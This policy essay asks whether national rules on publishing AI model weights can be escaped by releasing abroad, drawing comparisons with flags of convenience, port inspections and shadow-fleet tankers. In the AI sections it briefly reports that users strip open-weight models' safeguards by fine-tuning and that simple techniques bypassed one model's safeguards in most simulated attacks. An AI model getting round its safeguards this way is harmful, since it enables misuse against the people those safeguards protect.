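# Jurisdictional arbitrage and the limits of national rules on releasing AI model weights

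## Model weights, national law and how a rule is escaped

Jurisdictional arbitrage means placing an activity under another country's law to escape a stricter rule. Shipowners do it by registering vessels in Panama or Liberia, and rich families do it by holding money through companies in Jersey or the Cayman Islands. In artificial intelligence, the problem has come up over model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. A government that fears what people might do with it can adopt a release rule, which is a law or order that forbids, licenses or sets conditions on publishing model weights. But a developer in another country can still publish a similar model, and people anywhere can download it, including in the country with the rule.

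### What a release consists of

Developers train a model by running a very large number of examples through it and adjusting its numbers, called weights, until its outputs come close to what they want. Many keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send text and receive an answer. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) distinguishes this from open source, where the developer also releases the training data and code that others would need to replicate or study the model. The weights are the part that matters for a release rule, because a user can run a model without seeing its training data.

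On July 27, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K3 model on Hugging Face, a website for downloading models. Hours earlier, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) page there showed a countdown, a button for an email alert and a tally of 1,821 people waiting. The file held 2.8 trillion parameters (weights) in 1.56 terabytes, according to TechNews' *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026). Someone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection can download it in about three and a half hours.

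Moonshot released the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in two stages. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted on October 23 that the model was available through Moonshot's API and that the company promised the weights by November 4. Moonshot kept the promise, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the next day that the files were on Hugging Face. During the twelve days before the weights were released, Moonshot could have closed a customer's account or shut down the service. Afterwards, it could cut off access only for people who still used its servers.

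Publishing a model's weights can make commercial sense. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, suggests that publication could spread the model well beyond the company's own machines and help the company compete with American firms that keep their weights private. A developer who obeys a ban on publishing loses these potential benefits, which is a greater burden than the paperwork for a licence.

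### Why nobody can recall the file

A July 2024 report on open weights by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, describes in its *Background* chapter how a developer loses control of a model by publishing its weights. Outsiders can customise the model for far less than it costs to train one, and some will remove its safeguards by fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. They can run it on their own computers, where the developer cannot see how they use it. The developer also cannot withdraw access, because anyone who already has the file can pass it on even if Hugging Face deletes the model's page. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a system in which users' computers send pieces of a file to one another, so no single party can shut off the supply.

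The agency concedes that size matters. Large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where a legal demand for removal is probably more likely to succeed than against a small model on a laptop.

A release rule therefore has to apply before the weights are published. But NTIA points out that researchers mostly study models that have already been released, so proof that a model is dangerous enough to restrict may come only after its release. By then, a restriction can do little about that model and can at best restrict the next one.

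### Making a rule and enforcing it

International law distinguishes a state's power to make rules from its power to enforce them. A state may regulate what happens on its territory and what its nationals do anywhere, and many states also claim authority over foreign conduct that has substantial effects at home. But a state may enforce its rules on another state's territory only with that state's consent. The classic statement of this limit is the Permanent Court of International Justice's 1927 judgment in the *Lotus* case. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* struck a Turkish vessel on the high seas, killing eight Turks, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch. The court found that Turkey had broken no rule by doing so, but affirmed that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory without permission. Turkey was able to try the officer because the *Lotus* had sailed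 on to Constantinople.

On the same principles, the United States could write a law that covers an American engineer who uploads weights in Singapore, and perhaps a Chinese company whose files Americans download. The first would be a home-state control, a rule that a country imposes on its own developers, their staff and their owners, including what they do abroad. A country can also adopt a market-access rule, a condition that a product must meet before anyone sells or uses it there, wherever it was made. Either rule is easy to write, but to enforce it against someone abroad, a state needs a lever, a means of getting actors outside its territory to comply. Many levers work through a checkpoint, which is a place or service, such as a port or a dollar account, that the regulated party needs and that a state willing to act controls.

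Both developers and downloaders can get around a national rule on releasing model weights. A developer can publish from abroad. Some might move there for that purpose, which is arbitrage in the strict sense. Others, like Moonshot, were always abroad and so had no rule to escape, but the result is the same for the country with the rule. The authorities usually know which company published the weights, because its name is on the download page, but they cannot enforce the rule against it.

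A user who downloads model weights from abroad presents the opposite difficulty. The country's police and courts can reach this person, but a file on a private computer is hard to notice. A law aimed only at publishers does not cover such users. Banning possession would cover them, but the authorities would still have to find them.

### When escape pays

A small piece of arithmetic helps in comparing ships, banks and AI developers. Let C be the cost of complying with the rule at home and c the cost of complying with the law of a laxer country. Moving costs M. There is also a chance p that a state in control of a checkpoint shuts the mover out, in which case the mover loses something worth A, such as a market or a banking connection. Staying costs C. Leaving costs c + M + pA on average. Escape pays when

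C − c > M + pA

Suppose, with invented figures, that a release rule costs a developer $40 million in testing, delay and lost adoption, and that another country's law would cost it $5 million. Leaving would save $35 million, or $25 million after moving costs of $10 million. If exclusion would cost $200 million, leaving saves the developer money on average as long as the chance of exclusion is below 12.5% (25 divided by 200). The table varies these figures.

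| Invented case (millions of dollars) | C − c | M | p | A | M + pA | Does escape pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large sales at stake, weak enforcement | 35 | 10 | 5% | 200 | 20 | Yes |
| Large sales at stake, firm enforcement | 35 | 10 | 25% | 200 | 60 | No |
| Small sales at stake, certain exclusion | 35 | 10 | 100% | 20 | 30 | Yes |
| Developer already abroad, weak enforcement | 35 | 0 | 5% | 200 | 10 | Yes |

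In the third row, the developer has little to lose in the countries that object, so even certain exclusion would not change its decision, and regulators gain nothing from better detection. The fourth row describes a company that does not need to relocate. For this company, C is the cost of following the foreign rule, and deterrence depends entirely on pA.

A government can try to change any of the terms. It can reduce C − c by making its own rule less burdensome or persuading the laxer country to tighten its rule. Home-state controls that still apply to staff and owners abroad make moving less useful. Joint action by several countries raises A because the developer then risks losing all of those countries' markets at once.

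The same inequality applies to the user. Here C is the loss from doing without the model or the price of an approved one, M is the effort of finding a copy, p is the chance that the authorities notice, and A is the penalty. Because M is close to zero and p is very low, the penalty has to be harsh to deter anyone.

The formula is crude because it assumes developers act only on expected costs, when some publish out of conviction or because their government wants them to. It also overlooks that exclusion achieves less with AI than in the older cases. A state that shuts out a dangerous ship at least removes it from its waters, but shutting out a developer after publication punishes the company and leaves the file in circulation. The threat of exclusion therefore has to deter the developer before it publishes.

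Governments influence p by choosing how hard to enforce. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold include this choice in a game between regulators and firms. A government first decides whether to regulate, and firms then comply or evade. If they evade, the government either tolerates it or steps up enforcement, for instance by extending its law to foreign conduct with effects at home. Finally, a firm may leave the market. In their account, compliance is more likely when evasion costs more than compliance or when firms fear a later escalation. The first condition restates the inequality above. The second means that a firm may comply today even though p is low, if it expects p to rise.

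Lancieri and colleagues' argument about withdrawal fits open-weight models badly. They argue that when a firm withdraws from a country, the country keeps its regulatory integrity and protects its citizens but loses access to advanced technology. That holds for a service the company can switch off at the border. But if the developer of an open-weight model closes its local office and stops selling, residents can still download the model from elsewhere.

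They also extend the game to many countries, which compete for AI companies and so have a reason to keep c low. The laxer country can be a large one. They read the January 2025 executive order that rescinded several US safety measures as a possible invitation to firms to move operations to America. *AI regulation* (Lancieri 2025) describes a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation. Firms exploit differences between countries' rules, but if countries seal themselves off to prevent this, the market breaks up. The three authors expect fragmentation for now, with cooperation among countries that share interests.

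It is hard to say how often developers would actually relocate. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* chapter warns that restrictions could push investment and talent towards more permissive countries, and UNU's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, an essay by Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University, makes a similar prediction about burdensome safety audits. Neither names a developer that has moved for this reason, and the companies behind the strongest open-weight models of late 2026 did not need to move.

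### What one country gains by acting alone

Even if a country stops all its own developers from publishing model weights, the rule keeps a capability out of general circulation only until someone elsewhere releases an equivalent model. NTIA likewise concluded in 2024 that the risks would persist whatever the United States did, unless other capable countries adopted similar restrictions. The gap between the leading models and the best downloadable ones is therefore a rough upper limit on what a unilateral rule can achieve.

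Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured in days how far open-weight models trail closed ones. For each open-weight model, he took its score on a capability index and looked for the first publicly available closed model to have reached that score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model scored 368. Each gap grows by a day every day until the next open-weight release. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out.

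The release dates weaken the case for an American rule on its own. Amazon published Ergo on December 1, four weeks after Moonshot had published a model with a higher score. If the United States had forbidden Ergo's release, the general level of capability that anyone could download would, by this measure, have stayed the same. A rule would have had more effect if Anthropic had wanted to publish the weights of Fable 5.1 at the start of September. Blocking that release would have delayed the publication of weights at that level of capability by about two months.

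Other measurements give longer delays, though all are short compared with the time legislation takes. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general capability in early 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, reports a gap of roughly 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions outsiders cannot see. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so public tests may understate how far open-weight models lag.

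Cybersecurity is the field where governments have most reason to care about the answer. Barry puts the lag there at 6 to 7 months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the underlying scores in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, compared with 157 for a closed model released in March, 162 for one released in April and 171 for the leading models in October. They caution that some scores rest on only a few tests. The estimate also counts back from October, but GLM-5.3 came out in August, so the wait for an open-weight equivalent was closer to four or five months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), counts from release to release and reports a lag of 4 to 7 months for two earlier open-weight models, down from 6 to 10 months through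 most of 2025.

One developer has already held back a model while another published. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete cyberattacks on its own, and gave access only to selected defenders. By September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) had reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, published by Z.ai, had strong abilities of the same kind and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The team works for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Epoch AI's scores also put the two models fairly close together. Anthropic restricted access voluntarily, but a law binding only Anthropic would not have stopped Z.ai from publishing either.

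The months of delay had some value. Fasano and colleagues say that defenders used the head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A delay is useful when someone has a plan for using it, and much less useful when preparation would not reduce the danger.

The ceiling could also be too low. Developers learn from one another's published weights, and one argument NTIA lists for restriction is that it might limit rival countries' ability to build on American models. If so, withholding weights would lengthen the lag, and gaps measured while American companies were still publishing would understate what a rule could gain. That argument is somewhat weaker now that the best Chinese open-weight model is ahead of the best American one.

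### Nussbaum's claim

Among the pessimists, Brian Nussbaum, a scholar of security policy at the University at Albany, compares AI most fully with older industries. *Offshore* (Nussbaum, 2023) predicts that as countries begin to regulate AI effectively, firms will move it offshore, as they did with money. He imagines a company that wants to sway a neighbouring country's election with AI-written falsehoods. It uses a holding company in Bermuda to run an algorithm licensed from Ireland in a data centre leased in Brazil, on data bought from a country with weak privacy law, and sends the profits to Guernsey.

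He compares AI with illicit finance and shipping. Like illicit finance, AI moves almost instantly, involves assets that are hard to find or seize across borders, and benefits from differences between national rules. Governments have fought money laundering for decades with modest success, so he thinks AI will "likely be no easier" to control. Ships are huge and easy to track, yet their owners still built a worldwide system for avoiding regulation, so he argues that controlling something virtual should be "even more challenging". He does expect governments to try, by making large technology companies police their customers as banks do and by relying on joint task forces, whistleblowers and journalists, but he acknowledges that this may not work very well.

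The argument is strong on how cheaply firms can move (M) and how willingly some countries will receive them (c), but it deals much less with p and A. The owner of a large, visible ship can still choose a Liberian flag, but the ship has to enter ports whose governments can inspect it. Similarly, a bank in a secretive jurisdiction still needs other banks to pay anyone in dollars. If control in those industries came from the need for access to ports and other banks, then software's lack of physical form is less decisive than Nussbaum supposes.

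Nussbaum's imagined firm is also an easier target than a publisher of weights. It sells a service, collects revenue and leases a data centre for as long as it operates, so a government has months or years to find it and cut off something it depends on. He does not discuss a developer who uploads a file once, charges nothing for it and has few customers in the countries that object. To work against that developer, a checkpoint would have to control something the developer needs before the upload or something users need afterwards.

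## Flags of convenience and the inspection of foreign ships in port

A merchant ship has the nationality of the country where its owner registers it. The law of that country, called the flag state, applies aboard. On the high seas, no other state has authority over the ship, with a few exceptions such as piracy. An owner who dislikes the taxes or crewing rules at home can therefore register the ship elsewhere to put it under different law, and keep carrying the same cargo on the same route.

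### The move to Panama and Liberia

Around the time of the First World War, Panama became the first important open registry, a national ship register that accepts foreign owners. Critics call the flag of such a register a flag of convenience. In 1922 American owners moved two passenger liners, the *Reliance* and the *Resolute*, to Panama so that they could serve alcohol during Prohibition. Other owners switched to hire cheaper crews. More followed after 1939, when American neutrality law barred US-flagged ships from the war zone around Europe. In 1948 Edward Stettinius, a former US secretary of state, helped Liberia set up a competing register, which Americans ran from New York. By the late 1960s Liberia's registered fleet was larger than Britain's.

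Owners who registered their ships in Panama or Liberia saved on tax and wages. Both countries charged a registration fee and a yearly tax on tonnage, left income from international voyages untaxed, and let owners hire crews of any nationality. The US Maritime Administration estimated in 2011 that an American-flagged ship had cost about $20,000 a day to operate in 2010, and a foreign-flagged one about $7,500. Crew costs were roughly $13,700 and $2,600 a day, which accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the difference. Greek or Japanese owners would have saved less, because American wages are an extreme case.

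Most of the world's tonnage has now made this move. On January 1, 2026, Liberia's register held 447 million deadweight tons (a measure of carrying capacity), Panama's 350 million and the Marshall Islands' 318 million, according to *Maritime and other transport* (2026), a statistical page from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Together, these three registers hold about 45% of the world fleet's 2.5 billion tons, and adding Singapore and Hong Kong brings the share to 58%. Greek companies own 397 million tons, more than those of any other country, yet only 789 ships fly the Greek flag, according to *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* from ISL, a German shipping research institute.

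### Why control through the flag failed

A flag state has little reason to be strict with ships that never visit it. It earns fees from each ship, and an owner who objects to its surveys can move to another register. If a tanker sinks, the oil usually comes ashore in another country. The *Torrey Canyon*, which fouled the coasts of Cornwall and Brittany in 1967, and the *Amoco Cadiz*, which spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of crude off Brittany in 1978, were both registered in Liberia.

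Article 91 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets every state set its own conditions for registering ships but requires "a genuine link between the State and the ship." Article 94 obliges the flag state to exercise effective jurisdiction and control over its ships in administrative, technical and social matters. Neither article defines the link or gives other countries a remedy if it is missing.

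In 1997 Guinea arrested the *Saiga*, a tanker that had been refuelling fishing vessels off West Africa. *ITLOS Flags its Intent* (2001), a note on the case, lists a Cypriot owner, a Scottish manager, a Swiss charterer and the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. When Saint Vincent sued, Guinea answered that it did not have to recognise the ship's nationality. It argued that a flag state could carry out its duties only if it had jurisdiction over the owner or operator, and that Saint Vincent had none.

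The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea rejected the argument in *M/V "SAIGA" (No. 2)* (1999), a judgment that still governs the question. The tribunal examined how the genuine link requirement had entered the treaty. In 1956 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, had proposed that other states need recognise a ship's nationality only if the link existed. States left that proposal out of the 1958 convention on the high seas, and the 1982 convention followed the 1958 text. The tribunal concluded that the link requirement is meant to make flag states carry out their duties better, and that it gives other states no ground for challenging a registration. A country that finds a ship badly supervised may report the facts to the flag state, which must then investigate. The tribunal also found that Guinea had not proved the link was absent.

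Guinea had also pointed to the UN Convention on Conditions for Registration of Ships of 1986, which was written to specify what the link required. It would have obliged flag states to give their own nationals a role in either owning or crewing their ships. But it needed ratification by forty states with a quarter of the world's tonnage, and the states with the most tonnage had the least to gain from ratifying. The convention was not in force when the tribunal ruled and still is not. UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) reports that the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, is preparing non-mandatory guidelines or best practices on registration.

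Scholars have accused the tribunal of lending support to flags of convenience. In a speech responding to them, *The Law of the Sea and the International Regulation of Shipping*, the tribunal's president, Heidar (2026), argues that the *Saiga* case and the 2014 *Virginia G* case settled only the narrow point that a state may not refuse, on its own judgment, to recognise a foreign registration. The tribunal has not decided whether anything else follows when a flag state is unable or unwilling to control its ships, because nobody has brought it such a case. This is a fair reading of the judgments, but owners have had more than a quarter of a century to rely on the narrow point. Ships of this kind were also common in the tribunal's early cases. Treves, one of its judges at the time, found that all but two of the cases it had decided involved ships that had changed flags and had modest ties to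 the new one.

### How port-state control works

The law gives much more power to the port state, the country whose port a foreign ship enters. A port lies in a country's internal waters, where the country is sovereign. Heidar notes that the tribunal has held that freedom of navigation does not apply there and does not include a right to leave port for the open sea. A port state can therefore stop a ship from sailing even if it must accept the ship's Liberian papers.

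If only one port were strict, ships would mainly divert to neighboring ports. Eight North Sea states agreed in 1978 to inspect foreign ships jointly, and after the *Amoco Cadiz* disaster a larger group replaced that agreement with the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, signed in January 1982. The group now has 28 members, from Canada to Bulgaria, though it suspended Russia in May 2022. Its members apply existing international conventions on matters such as safety, pollution and crew conditions, and record every inspection in one database. Similar agreements cover most of the world's other coasts.

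Inspectors cannot board every ship, so they begin with a risk profile. *Vessels at risk and the effectiveness of Port State Control inspections* (Mejia, Cariou and Wolff, 2010) lists the seven factors in the profile the Paris group has used since 2011: the ship's type, its age, its flag, the body that certified it, the record of the company that operates it, and its deficiencies and detentions over the past 36 months. A good record saves an owner time, because a high-risk ship comes up for inspection about every six months, an ordinary one about once a year, and a low-risk one every two to three years.

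An inspector boards the ship, checks its certificates and walks round it. If something looks wrong, the inspector examines the ship in more detail. Inspectors record each breach as a deficiency and set a deadline for fixing it. According to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), members carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025 and found at least one deficiency in 60% of them, most often in fire safety.

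If a deficiency clearly endangers safety, health or the environment, the officer detains the ship until the owner fixes the problem, or lets it sail only as far as a named repair yard. Members detained ships 688 times in 2025. A ship with a poorly rated flag is banned from every port in the region after a third detention within two or three years, depending on the flag's rating. A first ban lasts at least three months, and later bans last longer. There were 45 bans from 2023 to 2025: 33 for repeated detentions, 11 for failing to turn up at the repair yard, and one for sailing away while under detention.

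The conventions' "no more favourable treatment" clause requires port states to apply a convention's standards even to ships from countries that have not ratified it. Owners therefore cannot avoid those standards in the ports of member countries by registering their ships in a non-member country, and a treaty can bind most of the world's ships before most flag states have joined. This depends on an agreed standard for inspectors to apply.

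### Ranking the flags

The Paris group also grades flag states. It counts inspections and detentions over three years for each flag with at least 30 inspections, and asks whether the detentions differ from a yardstick of 7% by more than chance would explain. For N inspections, the two limits are

7% of N ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93))

A flag with more detentions than the upper limit goes on the black list, one with fewer than the lower limit goes on the white list, and the rest are grey. The factor 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence. Panama had 5,731 inspections from 2023 to 2025, so 7% would be 401 detentions and the limits are 369 and 433. It had 338 detentions, so it is on the white list. For a flag with few inspections, the lower limit drops to zero, and having no detentions is enough to be on the white list. Poland is on the white list with no detentions in 43 inspections, while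 Morocco is grey with one detention in 43.

The table gives the figures for some large open registries, two traditional maritime countries and some of the worst performers. The percentages are detentions divided by inspections.

| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1,163 | 15 | 1.3% | White |
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
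| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Palau | 517 | 60 | 11.6% | Black |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

The largest open registries still do worse than Norway or Denmark, but Liberia's record is much closer to Norway's than to Cameroon's. The ten blacklisted flags account for about 5% of the region's inspections and about a fifth of its detentions. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the International Chamber of Shipping, the shipowners' association, scores flags on 19 criteria and finds at most one possible weakness in each of the five largest open registries. Many of the association's members use those registries, so the inspectors' figures are better evidence,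 but both show the same pattern.

### The double-hull rule

Port inspectors in Europe enforce standards that many countries have agreed on. The United States went further in 1990 and imposed its own standard. The year before, the single-hulled tanker *Exxon Valdez* had run aground in Alaska and spilled about 37,000 tonnes of crude oil. The Oil Pollution Act applied to tankers under any flag. It required new tankers to have double hulls, with a second steel skin inside the first and a gap between them. It also set dates after which existing single-hulled tankers could no longer trade to American ports, with most excluded by 2010.

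This is almost purely a market-access rule, and it worked because of what it regulated. A tanker lasts about 25 years, and few owners ordering one would give up access to the largest oil importer of the time for that long. Officials can also confirm that a ship has two hulls, and the owner cannot remove one after leaving port, so the rule protected other countries' coasts too. In 1992 the IMO made double hulls or an equivalent design the worldwide standard for new tankers. Owners could still send old single-hulled ships to countries with weaker rules. Europe and then the IMO brought forward the deadlines for retiring these ships after two more broke up, the *Erika* off France in 1999 and the *Prestige* off Spain in 2002.

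A rule on releasing model weights could take the same legal form as a port's double-hull requirement for foreign tankers, but users can remove a model's safeguards far more easily than a shipowner can remove a tanker's second hull.

### Insurers and classification societies

Classification societies, such as Lloyd's Register in London and DNV in Norway, write technical rules for building and maintaining ships and send surveyors to check that ships meet them. Many flag states, especially those with small administrations, authorise the societies to issue the safety certificates that the conventions require, so a country with few surveyors of its own can run a register of thousands of ships.

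Insurers make it hard for shipowners to avoid the classification societies. About a dozen protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, which are mutual insurers owned by shipowners, provide liability cover for most of the world's ocean-going tonnage. A ship that loses its class generally loses its cover. A tanker without proof of cover for oil pollution cannot lawfully enter the ports of countries that belong to the relevant international convention. The port state only has to ask for the certificate, because the insurer and the surveyor have already done much of the checking. Banks that lend against ships also ask for class and insurance.

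The owner pays the surveyor, however, and can change classification societies as easily as flags. The *Erika* held valid certificates from the Italian society RINA when it broke in two, and French courts later convicted RINA over the disaster. The Paris MoU therefore grades the societies too, and a society's poor grade counts against every ship it certifies. From 2023 to 2025, the Paris MoU attributed 26 detentions in 18,350 inspections (0.14%) to faults by DNV. For the minor societies it groups as "other", the figure was 35 in 342 (about 10%). RINA had 25 in 6,878 and is now in the top category.

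Governments can't always rely on insurers to enforce a rule, because insurers do so to protect their own money. The American act of 1990 also required a guarantee that someone would pay for a spill, but the P&I clubs refused to provide it because they feared being sued directly for very large sums. New specialist guarantors provided it instead, and tankers kept coming to American ports.

### What the inspections have achieved

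In the most encouraging result, from Sweden, ships had 63% fewer deficiencies at a repeat inspection than at the one before. *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2008) based this figure on 874 repeated inspections, drawn from 4,080 Swedish Maritime Administration records for 1996 to 2001. The study probably overstates the effect of inspection, because it has no comparison group of uninspected ships. A ship with unusually many faults on one visit would tend to have fewer on the next even if the owner did nothing special. The worst ships may also never have returned, in which case they would be missing from the comparison.

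The same three researchers later studied 42,071 inspections in the Indian Ocean from 2002 to 2009, more than half of them in Australia, and found more mixed results. For 28,330 inspections, they could check whether a fault found on the previous visit turned up again. A ship with a fire-safety deficiency last time was about 17 percentage points more likely to have one this time than a similar ship without that history. Problems with working conditions and structure persisted almost as strongly, and paperwork problems much less so. The two studies are compatible, because an owner can fix most of the listed faults and still put off the expensive ones. Mejia and colleagues found some kinds of fault especially persistent on ships over 25 years old, where repairs cost more.

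Neither study measures accidents, which the inspections are meant to prevent. Mejia and colleagues credit port-state control with a major part in the fall in maritime accidents, but they present this as the general view and concede that it is hard to identify an accident that an inspection prevented. Over those decades, ships also became newer and navigation equipment improved.

Detention rates are also an awkward measure, because they depend on which ships inspectors choose and what they look for. The Black Sea states detained 9.07% of the ships they inspected in 2025, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*. MarineLink reports that the US Coast Guard's rate was 0.94% in 2024. The Paris MoU's rate rose from about 3% before the pandemic to 4.18% in 2025. The Paris MoU says it cannot trace the rise to any one kind of fault, but it treats the figure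 as a possible sign of falling standards. Meanwhile, the number of black-listed flags has fallen to ten, from the 14 reported for 2018 in Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Annual Report 2018 Published*.

Some ships escape the system altogether by sailing past without calling at a port in the region, and many sanctioned tankers do so.

### Why some registers raised their standards

Several large registers have raised their standards, even though competition for owners might be expected to make them laxer. *Flagging Standards* (2006), by Elizabeth DeSombre, a political scientist at Wellesley College, argues that this happened because other actors found benefits they could withhold from ships on flags with poor standards. Port states offered fewer inspections and less delay, and trade unions offered freedom from labour disputes. Once owners wanted those benefits, a register could gain business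 by qualifying for them. DeSombre expects standards to settle in the middle, since a register needs to be good enough to keep its ships moving and gains little by going further.

Panama, for example, expelled sanctioned tankers and set new age limits after it fell to the grey list, according to Lloyd's List. The Maritime Executive reports that it also screened new registrations more strictly and acted against risky ships before they reached European ports. Panama lost about 5% of its tonnage as a result, but it regained the white list. Guinea could not have compelled Panama to police its ships, but Panama did so because port inspectors had made its poor reputation a burden on shipowners.

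Part of this improvement probably came from Panama's worst ships moving to other registers, which would mean that its record improved by more than the world's shipping did. Large registers also serve large companies, and oil majors and other big customers vet the ships they hire. DeSombre's argument covers registers that want such customers, but it applies less to Cameroon or the Comoros, which can make money from owners the other registers turn away.

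### Crews

Wages were the largest saving from a foreign flag, and port-state control has had little effect on them. The Maritime Labour Convention of 2006 requires owners to give seafarers a written contract and pay the agreed wages, and it sets standards for food, cabins, rest and medical care. Inspectors can enforce these rules, but the convention sets no binding minimum wage. The International Labour Organization only recommends one, which is $690 a month in basic pay for an able seafarer in 2026. A port inspector can therefore detain a ship if its owner has not paid the crew, but not because the pay in a lawful contract is low.

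From September to November 2024 the Paris members focused on wages and contracts, and detained 30 of 3,863 ships (0.78%) over them. The Paris MoU considers this a good result. It is good in that most owners pay what they have agreed to pay, but conditions aboard look worse. In 2025 about a fifth of all deficiencies fell under the labour convention, about the same as in 2023, and health protection, medical care and welfare alone made up 10%. Human Rights at Sea's *Paris MoU report highlights Maritime Labour Convention non compliance* argues that little has changed for crews over decades.

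The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), a global body of unions, has done more about pay than governments have. Since 1948 it has campaigned to make owners register ships in the countries where the owners are based, but that effort failed, as the tonnage figures show. The federation also set out to raise wages on the ships that stayed under foreign flags. In ports where its members worked the docks, they could refuse to unload a ship without an ITF agreement, and an idle ship loses money by the hour. Thousands of ships now sail under such agreements, with pay above the recommended minimum, and ITF inspectors recover tens of millions of dollars in unpaid wages a year.

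The method works only where dockers are organised and the law lets them take industrial action on behalf of ships' crews. Britain restricted such action in the 1980s. In the *Viking* case of 2007, the European Court of Justice ruled that unions must justify industrial action meant to stop a company from changing flags. Even where the ITF succeeds, the wages it secures are far below American or Scandinavian ones, and the owners of the worst ships pay their crews nothing. In 2024 the federation counted 312 ships that owners had abandoned with more than 3,000 seafarers aboard.

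### The sums for one ship

The escape condition, C − c > M + pA, shows why owners kept their foreign flags but repaired their ships. Suppose a bulk carrier earns $15,000 a day (an invented figure) and is inspected twice a year. *The Inspection Iceberg*, by RightShip, a company that vets ships for their customers, puts the average detention at 5.6 days. A detention of that length would cost the owner $84,000 in lost earnings.

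Moving the ship from the American register to Liberia's would save the owner about $12,600 a day, or $4.6 million a year, based on the Maritime Administration's figures. In 2025, inspectors under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding detained Liberian ships in 4.7% of inspections, which makes the expected loss from detention about $8,000. Port-state control is not an obstacle to this move and was not designed to be one.

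Now suppose the owner moves the ship to the Comoros flag and skips $250,000 a year of maintenance. The flag's detention rate was 23.6% in 2025, so two inspections a year bring an expected loss of about $40,000 from delay, well below the maintenance saved. But inspectors will not release a detained ship until the owner has repaired it. If repairs cost $300,000 each time, they add an expected $142,000 a year. Six inspections in three years also carry roughly a 15% chance of a third detention, which brings a ban. If a ban costs $2 million in lost trade, that adds another $99,000 a year. The total is about $280,000, slightly more than the owner saves. Neglect would still save money for an owner with little European business to lose or an old ship close to scrapping, and such owners still fill the black list.

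Half of that deterrent comes from the repairs, which the port state can require because it is holding the ship. No government can hold a published model in the same way.

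## The shadow fleet and the limits of port inspection

A tanker that carries Russian crude from Primorsk, on the Baltic, to India can sail past much of Europe without having to enter a port where inspectors could detain it. Coastal states must generally let it through, because foreign ships have a right of passage through territorial waters and international straits. Officials use the term "shadow fleet" for tankers like this one, which carry oil from sanctioned countries without relying on Western shipping companies, insurers or banks. Iran and Venezuela used such ships before Russia did. Russia's part of the fleet grew after Western governments tried to use insurance and shipping services to control its oil exports.

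### The price cap

In December 2022, ten months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the European Union banned seaborne imports of Russian crude. The EU and the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, also capped the price of Russian crude sold to other countries at $60 a barrel. FleetLeaks' *Russia's 'Shadow Fleet' Grows to 600 Vessels, EU Reports* (2026) explains that Western companies could not ship, insure or finance a cargo sold for more, but India and China could keep buying. The governments wanted to reduce Russia's earnings per barrel while keeping its oil on the world market, because removing it would have raised prices for everyone.

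Insurance looked like a strong way to enforce the price cap because the main P&I clubs are based in G7 countries or their allies. But shipowners and insurers do not normally see what the buyer paid. They rely on an attestation, in which the oil trader declares that the price was within the cap. Wickenden and Levi (2026), in *July 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions*, identify fraud in these attestations as a major weakness. Obscure traders in places such as the United Arab Emirates and Hong Kong handle most Russian crude, and they can understate the price. Wickenden and Levi want insurers to demand a bank-verified statement instead. They work for the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), a Finnish think tank that favours tighter sanctions.

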